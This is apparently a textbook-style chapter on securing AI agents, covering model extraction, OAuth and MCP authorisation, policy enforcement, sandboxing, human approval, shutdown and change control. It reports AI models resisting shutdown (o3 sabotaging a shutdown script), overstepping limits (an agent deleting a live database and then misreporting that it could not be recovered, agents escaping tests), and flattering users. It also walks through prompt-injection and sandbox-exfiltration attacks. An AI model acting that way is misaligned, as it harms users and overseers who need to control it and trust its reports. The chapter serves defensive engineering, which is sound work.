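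Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the entire final projection matrix of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, confirming that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its entire matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to stop customers from combining features in the way the attack required.

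The attack reached only one layer, which is not enough to run a copy of the model. But a provider could easily have missed the leak if it reviewed the two features separately, because each had legitimate uses and the leak came from combining them. ETSI recommends that developers evaluate whether a model's outputs let anyone reverse-engineer its non-public parts. A simpler precaution is to return only what callers need. The shop's email classifier returns only a label, without scores, because the software that sorts the mail doesn't use anything else.

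### Copying a model through its answers

Hiding the scores doesn't stop distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The copy has different weights but acquires some of the original's abilities. Companies normally use distillation on their own models, but it counts as model extraction if an outsider does it without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported the same month that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to draw out its reasoning. The US agencies accused Chinese developers of the same practice in September. Anthropic and Google have a commercial interest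 in the matter, and outsiders can't check their attributions without the account records.

Anthropic's figures work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. Spreading queries across accounts also speeds up attacks on a model's scores. An attack that needs two million queries would take 23 days from one account at 60 a minute, but less than six hours from 100 accounts. Limits per account therefore work only if the provider also makes accounts hard to create and looks for groups that share payment details or send similar prompts. Some providers also show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which gives a copier less to train on. These measures can't entirely stop a patient copier, because useful answers can also be used to train another model.

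### Whose authority an agent uses

The APIs that an agent calls have to guard against the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a trusted program into misusing its privileges. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a company whose agent approves purchases and writes to vendors. To save effort, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

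The finance system in this scenario presumably checks that a request comes from the procurement agent, which is true. It doesn't check who asked the agent, or whether that person could have approved the payment. A better design passes that information along with the request and allows only what everyone involved may do:

allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ permissions for this task.

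The agent first needs its own identity. If it borrows an employee's account, its actions look like the employee's, and nobody can cancel its access separately. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing all agents in a trusted registry and refusing any key that isn't on the list. They also recommend that no agent be able to change its own privileges, and that any delegation from one agent to another have an expiry time and a recorded chain of who granted it.

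An agent acting on behalf of a user needs a credential that identifies them both. The usual standard is OAuth, in which an authorisation server issues access tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. An access token can contain the identities of the user and the agent, the service that may accept it (the audience), what it permits (the scope) and when it expires.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage from theft. Many services check a token's signature without contacting the authorisation server, so a token may keep working until it expires, even after someone cancels it. A thief can use a five-minute token for at most five minutes. For privileged calls, ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend fresh cryptographic proof of the agent's identity each time and a central service that decides whether to allow each request.

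Checking every request is also the basis of zero trust, an approach in which a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025), by BSI (Germany's federal cybersecurity agency) and ANSSI, applies this approach to LLMs. Its six principles are authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. The paper is not binding and doesn't prescribe particular technologies.

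Standards written specifically for agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking companies how they identify agents, delegate a person's authority to them and link each action to whoever authorised it. NIST proposed a project to demonstrate solutions using existing standards, including OAuth, but set no requirements. For now, a company building an agent therefore has to adapt methods designed for people and ordinary software.

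### One refund from request to log

The shop's harness has so far held the payment service's key, so a flaw in the harness could expose the key. The engineers move it to a small refund service, the only program that can pay customers. Customers may only request refunds, and only for their own orders. The agent passes each request to the refund service, which approves or rejects it.

For the cracked kettle, the process is as follows.

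1. **Token issue.** The customer logs in through the shop's link. The harness proves its own identity to the authorisation server and asks for a token to act for this customer. The server confirms that the agent is in its registry and issues a token that lasts five minutes. The token names the customer and the agent, works only at the refund service, and has the scope "refund:request".
2. **The call.** The privileged model requests $30 for the kettle in order 55310, giving "damaged" as the reason. The harness attaches the token, which the model never sees.
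3. **Token check.** The refund service verifies the token's signature, audience, scope and expiry time.
4. **Argument validation.** It checks that the order number has the right format, the amount is a number with at most two decimal places and the reason is on the list. It rejects any extra field.
5. **Policy check.** It looks up the order in the shop's database and applies the policy below. It locks the order while doing so, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both find that no refund had yet been paid.
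6. **Payment.** The refund service calls the payment company with its own key. It includes a unique request number, so that a repeated message after a network fault can't pay twice.
7. **Logging.** It records the time, case, customer, agent, arguments, decision and payment number. The log contains an identifier for the token but not the token itself, which a reader of the log could otherwise use until it expired.

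The policy allows a refund only if every line is true.

```
allow request_refund(order, item, amount, reason) if
    token.audience = "refund-service"
    token.scope    = "refund:request"
    token.agent    = "support-agent"
    order.customer = token.customer
    order.date is within the last 30 days
    item is in order
    item.price < $50
    amount > 0 and amount <= item.price
    reason is "damaged", "missing" or "wrong item"
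    order has no earlier refund
    agent's refunds today + amount <= $1,000
otherwise refuse
```

If a hidden instruction makes the model request a refund on someone else's order, the service refuses the request because it doesn't meet the fourth condition. The service also refuses a request for $500, and it logs both refusals. A false claim of damage can still pass, but the last condition limits what such claims could cost in a day.

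The token shows that this agent may request refunds for this customer, and the policy determines whether this refund is acceptable. A service that checked only the token would let the agent refund anything the customer had ever bought.

### The theft of the Drift tokens

In August 2025 an attacker used an AI product's access tokens to steal data from hundreds of companies. The sales-software company Salesloft owns the product, Drift, which is a chat agent for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support cases, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

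Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attacker used these tokens between 8 and 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. The attack may have affected more than 700 organisations. It didn't require prompt injection. Google's subsidiary Mandiant found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens from there. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

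The attacker also searched the stolen records for more credentials. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the data and replaced them all. Customers often paste such secrets into support messages, so giving a support agent access to old cases can also expose credentials.

Limiting each token to a single service wouldn't have helped, because the attacker used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. Shorter access token lifetimes would have helped only if the attacker couldn't also steal the refresh tokens, which are longer-lived credentials that software exchanges for new access tokens. Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss wherever Drift could read records it didn't need.

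The most effective choice would have been to make the tokens unusable by anyone but Drift. The identity company Okta had restricted its Salesforce connection to approved network addresses, and the attacker's attempt to use Okta's token failed. Sender-constrained tokens also prevent others from using a stolen token, but without relying on addresses. The client must sign each request with a private key, so a copied token can't be used without that key. The key needs to be stored separately from the token, preferably in hardware that doesn't allow it to be exported, or an attacker could steal both. The shop's refund service requires such a signature from the harness.

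### What the Model Context Protocol requires

An agent that used services from 20 companies once needed separate connecting code for each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives these services a common format. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client, usually part of the harness, requests a list of the tools and sends calls to the server. The protocol's July 2026 release announcement reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

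The current rules date from 28 July 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorisation is still optional. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the client should take their credentials from that computer's settings. Remote servers that use authorisation should follow a version of OAuth, which normally works like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorisation server. It should also state the scope required, such as "files:read".
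2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server, preferably by giving a web address where it publishes a description of itself.
3. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. It sends the address of the MCP server it wants to use and a hash of a secret it has just generated. The user logs in and approves.
4. The browser brings back a one-time code. If the response names the authorisation server that issued it, the client must check that this is the server it contacted.
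5. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code couldn't do this.
6. The client sends the token with every request. Each time, the MCP server must check that the token is valid and meant for it.

The check in step 4 is new and stops an attacker who runs one authorisation server from tricking a client into handing over a code issued by another. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, notes that the July version also ties a client's own credentials to the authorisation server that issued them.

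If a later call needs more access, the server can specify the missing scope and the client can prompt the user to grant it. An agent can therefore start with read access and request write access only when a task needs it.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token on to another service. If the server needs that service, it must obtain a separate token. Otherwise, a token meant for a calendar tool might also give access to a payroll system that doesn't check which service the token was issued for. The document recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

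A confused deputy can also arise when an MCP server acts as a proxy, passing requests on to another company's API. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a proxy that uses one fixed ID with that company for all its users. Once a user approves the proxy, a cookie in the browser can record the approval. An attacker can then register a client with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the company's login page skips the approval screen because the ID and cookie match the earlier approval, and the authorization code can reach the attacker. The document therefore requires such proxies to get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

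### What MCP leaves to implementers

A company can't assume that an MCP server checks who is calling, because a server can comply with the protocol without having any authorisation. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) makes the rules sound stricter than they are by reporting that the July version mandates OAuth 2.1. Aleinikov's *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (2026) reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, though this figure comes from a personal blog and some of those servers may offer only public information.

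Dhamsania (2026) warned in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. The protocol's developers now promise at least 12 months' notice before they remove a feature, which gives companies time to upgrade but also lets them delay upgrading.

The July version made MCP stateless, so each request carries everything the server needs and the protocol no longer keeps a session. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argued that this moves responsibility for security from the protocol to developers and the endpoints they run. For example, a server that needs to remember a shopping basket now returns a reference to it, which the model passes back in later calls. A prompt injection could make the model pass a different reference, so the server must check that the basket belongs to the user named in the token.

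SC Media also reported a warning from the security company Akamai about requests whose header and body don't match. Requests now give the tool's name in both a header, which a security gateway can read quickly, and the body. If the header names a search tool and the body names one that deletes files, a gateway that reads only the header might approve the deletion. The server should reject any request in which the two names differ. Akamai also warned that developers may expose secrets by copying sensitive values into headers.

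MCP also doesn't define each server's own policy. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorisation server establishes who is asking and what access they have, and the MCP server enforces the scopes and its own local rules. MCP could carry the shop's refund request, but the engineers would still have to write every condition on orders and amounts. They would also need to detect tool descriptions that change after approval.

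The shop uses one outside MCP server, which a delivery company runs for tracking parcels. The token for that server permits only tracking, and the harness treats every reply as untrusted text. The refund service has no MCP interface because only the shop's own harness calls it.

### Rules that change with the task

Scopes such as "files:write" are usually too broad for a single task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. An agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box.

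If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and text from the issue may already be in its context. Resetting the context before choosing new permissions is secure but discards the agent's work. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore call for policy languages that let software determine exactly how a new rule changes what an agent is allowed to do.

A system called ceLLMate applies rules for browser agents to the web requests the browser sends, rather than to the agent's clicks and keystrokes. It is hard to tell what a click will do from its position on the screen. But when a click submits a comment, for example, the browser sends a request that identifies the page and the action.

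Progent is one such policy language. A model writes a list of permitted tool calls, and ordinary code enforces it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on the call's arguments, with forbidding rules taking precedence. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns an error explaining the refusal, so the agent can try another way of completing the task.

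Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's own Slack account, so a model proposes also allowing tools that read email and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

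Progent treats these changes differently according to whether they give the agent new powers. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and otherwise an expansion. Limiting posts to one name is a narrowing, which Progent applies automatically. Adding a tool is an expansion and needs approval, whether the reason is Alice's email or an attack. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If a refund limit falls from $50 to $30, no such call exists. If it rises to $60, a refund of $55 is one.

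Persuasive wording in an injection doesn't affect the solver's result, so the agent's permissions can't grow without approval. Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios.

| Benchmark | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| | First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| | Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
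| | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| | Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |
| | Rules written by hand | 0% |

Utility stayed close to that of the undefended agent on both benchmarks. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would have few to approve. Progent also helped models that already resisted injection well. With Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

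The 1.0% and 3.9% results don't test Progent's guarantee, because the evaluation automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The results show that the policies were usually sensible even without that guarantee. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Progent controls tool calls but not text, so it can't stop an injection from making a summary misleading. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticized an earlier version for this and added that the guarantees depend on policies that people may write incorrectly. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. For example, if a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, a planted review could influence which one it buys.

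A more serious problem for the shop is that Progent bases its first policy on the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is honest. Like a fixed plan, that policy offers little protection when a stranger writes the request. The shop's engineers therefore write the refund policy by hand, and no model can propose changes to it.

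## Isolation, human approval and shutdown

The refund policy protects only one tool, and other parts of the shop's system handle material from strangers without a similar policy. The mail collector opens any attachment that arrives, and another program resizes customers' photos for staff. A flaw in either could let an attacker run code on the shop's server. Many agents, especially coding agents, also run code by design. No one can list every safe command in advance, so designers restrict what the code can reach.

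### Processes, containers and virtual machines

The strength of a sandbox depends mainly on what it shares with the computer underneath. Programs open files and network connections by sending requests, called system calls, to the kernel (the core of the operating system). Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in how the kernel handles one may give a program control of the whole machine.

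The lightest sandbox is a restricted process, which runs like any other program except that the kernel blocks certain system calls and access to most files. A container gives the program its own view of the files, processes and network, but still uses the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the real computer. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the real computer.

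| Sandbox | Shares with the computer | Cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel and any permitted files | Almost none | A coding agent on its user's laptop |
| Container | The kernel | Starts in about a second | Code that the company mostly trusts |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and hardware | Memory for a second kernel; starts in seconds, or a fraction of a second for stripped-down versions | Code or files that an attacker may have written |

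Attackers can escape from both containers and virtual machines. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in runc, the program that starts most containers, that let a malicious container reach files on its host computer. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed flaws in its VMware products that attackers were already using to escape from virtual machines, although they first needed administrator rights inside one.

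Configuration mistakes can make the choice of sandbox irrelevant. For example, engineers sometimes give a container access to the service that creates containers. A program inside that container can then create a second one that can read the computer's entire disk. In August 2026, the UK's NCSC warned that agents may find such weaknesses themselves, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

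The shop runs its mail collector and photo program in a small virtual machine, which it destroys and rebuilds after each batch of emails. An attacker who gets in through an attachment therefore loses access to that machine when the batch ends.

### Files, network and credentials

When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, it argued that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. If a program can write to any file but has limited network access, it may still change a script that another program later runs outside the sandbox with full network access. A program that can connect anywhere can send out every file it is allowed to read, even if its file access is limited. A coding agent also shouldn't be able to edit its harness's settings, because those may include the sandbox's rules.

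Mascellino reports that the NCSC recommends blocking all network connections by default where possible, then allowing the necessary ones through an allowlist or a "service-aware" proxy. An allowlist limits which addresses a program can reach, but not what it does there. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Claude's code sandbox could send a user's files to an attacker even though its allowlist was short. The list included Anthropic's API, so an injected instruction could make Claude upload the files there with the attacker's API key, which put them in the attacker's account. A service-aware proxy could have rejected any key except the user's.

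Credentials should stay outside the sandbox because any code running inside it could read credentials stored there. The web version of Claude Code, for example, keeps the user's GitHub token in a separate proxy. The sandbox sends its request to the proxy with a much weaker credential. The proxy checks that the request is permitted (for example, that it changes the right branch of the project) and only then adds the real token. An attacker who controls the sandbox can still misuse the proxy while that control lasts, but can't steal the token and use it elsewhere.

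The NCSC advises counting API keys, OAuth grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", everything one compromise could damage. In the shop, a separate program holds the mail server password and passes each message into the virtual machine. The virtual machine can connect only to the harness's intake queue, so malicious code inside it could forge emails but could not read the customer database.

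### Which actions need approval

A sandbox can't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take, but designers can require a person to approve the most serious ones. Joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners calls for human approval of high-impact actions, according to dig.watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

The NCSC wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's three levels of autonomy. With a human in the loop, the agent suggests actions and a person carries them out. With a human on the loop, a person approves each step. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts alone. Other writers often use "on the loop" to mean that a person only watches the agent and can step in.

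One agent can work at different levels for different actions, depending on how much harm each action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The shop's staff want to give the agent more powers, so the engineers sort its current and proposed actions by level.

| Action | Worst likely harm | Can the shop undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the verified customer's account | Very little | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
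| Save a case note | Misleads a later case | Yes | Automatic |
| Refund up to $50 | $50, or $1,000 in a day | Rarely | Automatic, within the refund policy |
| Refund more than $50 (proposed) | The price of the item | Rarely | Staff approve each one |
| Change a delivery address (proposed) | A stolen parcel | Until the parcel leaves | Staff approve each one |
| Email all customers (proposed) | A fraudulent message to everyone | No | No such tool |

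A rough calculation can help with the cases in between. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that a reviewer catches it and c the cost of the review. The review is worth its cost if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose 1% of refund requests are fraudulent, a reviewer would catch half of those, and a review costs 50 cents of staff time. For a $50 refund, the expected saving is 0.01 × 0.5 × $50, or 25 cents, so the review costs more than it saves. For a $400 refund, the expected saving is $2. The calculation works less well for harms that are hard to price, such as the exposure of a customer's address.

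Designers can also make actions reversible instead of requiring human approval. An agent can archive files instead of deleting them, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that staff can cancel them. In May, ASD's ACSC and its partners advised putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The web-agent company TinyFish interpreted this as telling companies to "design for recovery, not correctness".

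The designer must decide which actions need approval, and ordinary code must enforce that decision. If the agent decides, an attacker can bypass approval by injecting an instruction that makes the agent treat a payment as routine. The agent can also make mistakes without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an investor, Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones, which works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

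The approval rule must also cover totals. If approval starts at $50, an agent could avoid it by splitting a $400 refund into payments under $50. The shop's refund service prevents this by allowing only one refund per order.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove they were careless, since most of a coding agent's requests are harmless. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be a better measure, but it can't be calculated from the 93% figure.

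Experiments on visual search suggest that people are bad at spotting rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a command is a different task, but harmful requests may make up even less than 1% of what a reviewer sees.

An approval screen can mislead the person reading it. In September 2025, the security company Checkmarx showed that text planted in a bug report could make Claude Code fill its approval request with harmless-looking explanation, pushing the dangerous command out of view. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should therefore write the request and show the exact call first.

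Asking for approval less often can reduce fatigue. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code, because the agent could work freely inside the sandbox and needed approval only to go beyond it. The remaining requests also deserve more attention, because a larger share of them may be harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the sandbox removes 840 of the harmless ones, one in 160 of the remaining requests is harmful. The 84% figure comes from the product's developer and covers only coding. An agent that mostly sends emails and payments would benefit less, because those actions are meant to affect the world outside the sandbox.

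Software can also decide which actions to allow, as Claude Code's auto mode does, but it makes errors too. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Nobody has published a good comparison with human reviewers on the same actions.

Some users stop approving individual steps and watch the agent instead. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching works for a code change that the user can reverse, but not for a payment that completes in a second. Greenberg also writes in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* that agents act too fast for people to spot problems easily.

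Some official advice still relies heavily on people. According to *Cyber roundup*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage in a test case. The roundup adds that vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. If vigilance means approving a stream of routine requests, this advice is hard to reconcile with the evidence on fatigue. It is more convincing if it means having staff who know what normal activity looks like and have time to investigate anything unusual.

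Companies can test how well their reviewers catch bad requests. Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons among the real bags to test screeners and keep them alert. The shop does the same by adding a few fake requests each month, such as an address change for a customer who never asked for one. If staff approve more than one in ten of the fakes, the engineers reduce the number of requests staff must review or take the action away from the agent.

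### Designing the shutdown

A command to stop only adds text to an agent's context, and the agent can ignore it, as the OpenClaw agent did when it tried to clear Summer Yue's inbox. In 2025, the research group Palisade tested models that could edit the script meant to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Newer models may behave differently, but a shutdown control that an agent can't reach doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

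Killing the agent's process isn't enough either, because its credentials may still work and other programs may hold jobs it created. The shop's engineers write the following procedure.

1. **Block new actions.** A member of staff sets a stop flag in a database that the agent can't edit. The refund service and the mail sender read the flag before every action and refuse if it is set, or if they can't read it. This takes effect immediately, even for access tokens that have a few minutes left.
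2. **Revoke credentials.** The authorisation server stops issuing tokens to the agent, and an engineer cancels the live API keys for both models.
3. **Stop queued work.** The harness freezes unsent replies and repeat attempts at failed calls, and sends new emails to staff. If it kept the queue active, a restart could carry out the attacker's request.
4. **Preserve records.** An engineer copies the virtual machine's disk and memory before destroying it. The logs are already on another server.
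5. **Find out what happened.** Staff use the payment request numbers to see which refunds went through, then contact any customers affected.
6. **Decide on a restart.** The head of operations decides, after the engineers have identified the cause and tested the fix.

A company may hesitate to use a switch that stops everything. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that poor visibility into an incident can lead a company to suspend more of a system than necessary. The shop therefore has separate flags for refunds and replies. If someone is abusing refunds, the shop can turn off refunds and still answer customers' other questions.

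The speed of a shutdown matters less than it may appear. If an agent causes harm at a rate r, the total is roughly

r × (t<sub>detect</sub> + t<sub>stop</sub>),

where t<sub>detect</sub> is the time until someone notices and t<sub>stop</sub> the time the shutdown takes. An attack that nobody notices for three hours does almost as much harm with a ten-second shutdown as with a one-minute one. At 20 false refunds a minute, the shop would reach its $1,000 daily limit within a minute, before anyone could react. For refunds the limit is therefore the more important protection. Replies had no such limit, so the engineers set one of 60 an hour.

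They also test the procedure every three months with a fake refund that should fail once the flag is set. In the first drill, the refund service stops at once, but the program that resends failed emails keeps running for 20 minutes because nobody has made it check the flag.

### Government advice after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic, Google and Meta also said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer. Three sets of government advice followed.

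The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August and said that formal guidance would replace it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported that earlier NCSC guidance had told organisations to plan for misuse and loss of control. The August advice adds practical detail about containment. Besides the network and credential controls, Mascellino reports, it recommends running the agent separately from the service that runs the model, making a named person responsible for each agent's operation, and being able to halt an agent immediately, which may include cutting its connection to the model. The NCSC also warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because attackers may bypass them.

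The Australian Signals Directorate's September guidance, announced in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, covers how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. It continues the agency's July update on the same subject. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that the agency was urging controls in the harness. The harness is the software that most companies can change, but it can enforce limits only if the agent can't alter it. Any code the agent runs therefore belongs in a separate sandbox.

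The third text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), covers what to do when containment fails. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff who are ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting evidence; stopping the activity |
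| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Under these practices, developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Developers should also have a written policy that specifies the response to each kind of incident, software that enforces the policy automatically, and drills to practise the response. Johnson says senior executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

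Monitoring is a weak point. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The practices call for companies to validate and secure their monitors. They also recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls by attacking them before use, with AI systems doing so only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.

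Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued in December that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents and coordinating with affected parties, but these steps are voluntary and left to the organisation whose agent caused the harm.

NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to limit agents' network access, with a strict allowlist where possible. A developer could go further and train its most capable models with no live internet access. Unlike a fast shutdown, this doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, although an agent might still find a flaw in the isolation.

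For the shop, the October practices are useful mainly as a model for its incident plan, but their central definition, that of a control incident, is too narrow. It covers only significant actions by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. An agent that leaks an address because of a hidden line in an email is following an attacker's instructions, so the leak wouldn't count. The shop's plan therefore covers any harmful action by the agent, whatever the cause. It also treats three refused refund requests from one sender within an hour as a warning, after which the harness passes that sender's emails to staff.

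## Managing changes to models, prompts, tools and data

Harmful behaviour can also start with an update. If an engineer shortens a prompt or the model provider adjusts its servers, a system that passed every test last month may behave differently today. Attackers use updates too, because a new version of a trusted component usually gets the same access as the old one.

### What can change a system's behaviour

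A change to any of these parts can alter what the shop's agent does.

| Part | Example of a change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning on new sample replies | The engineers or the model company |
| System prompt | A limit on the length of replies | The engineers |
| Settings | Less reasoning before each answer | The engineers, or the model company through its defaults |
| Harness | A new field in the quarantined model's form | The engineers |
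| Tool descriptions | New wording that makes the model choose a tool more often | The tool's owner |
| Document store | A revised refund policy | Two named employees |
| Permissions | A higher refund limit | The engineers |
| The provider's service | New software on the servers that run the model | The model company |

ETSI's standard covers even small changes. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threat modelling and risk management to address the risks of every new or updated setting, at any stage of the life cycle. Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works.

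Separate logs for each part would not show which versions were running together, so the shop gives every combination a release number and a version record. The values in this example are invented.

| Part | Release 41 | Release 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, both roles | Version of 2 September | Same |
| Fine-tuning data | Sample replies, set 3 | Same |
| Email classifier | email-sorter 1.3 | Same |
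| Complete prompts | Hash c41a… | Hash e09b… |
| Settings | Version 5 | Same |
| Form | Version 6 | Version 7, adds a "needed by" date |
| Harness and packages | Build 318 | Build 322 |
| Tool descriptions | Version 9 | Same |
| Help articles | Snapshot of 9 November | Snapshot of 16 November |
| Permissions and refund policy | Version 12 | Same |
| Test report | Report 41 | Report 42 |

Every log entry includes the release number, so if a customer complains about a reply, staff can find the exact prompt, model and policy behind it. The harness compares its files with the approved record when it starts, and stops if anything differs. Help articles change too often for a full release each time, so the harness records a new snapshot whenever staff publish an article.

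Many model companies offer a general model name, which always points to the newest version, and dated names, which each point to one fixed version. The shop uses a dated name. ETSI provision 5.4.1-3 encourages this arrangement by recommending that developers help operators evaluate model changes, for example through versioned APIs and early access to new versions. However, the software that runs the model can still change under a dated name.

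### Five updates that went wrong

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

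OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

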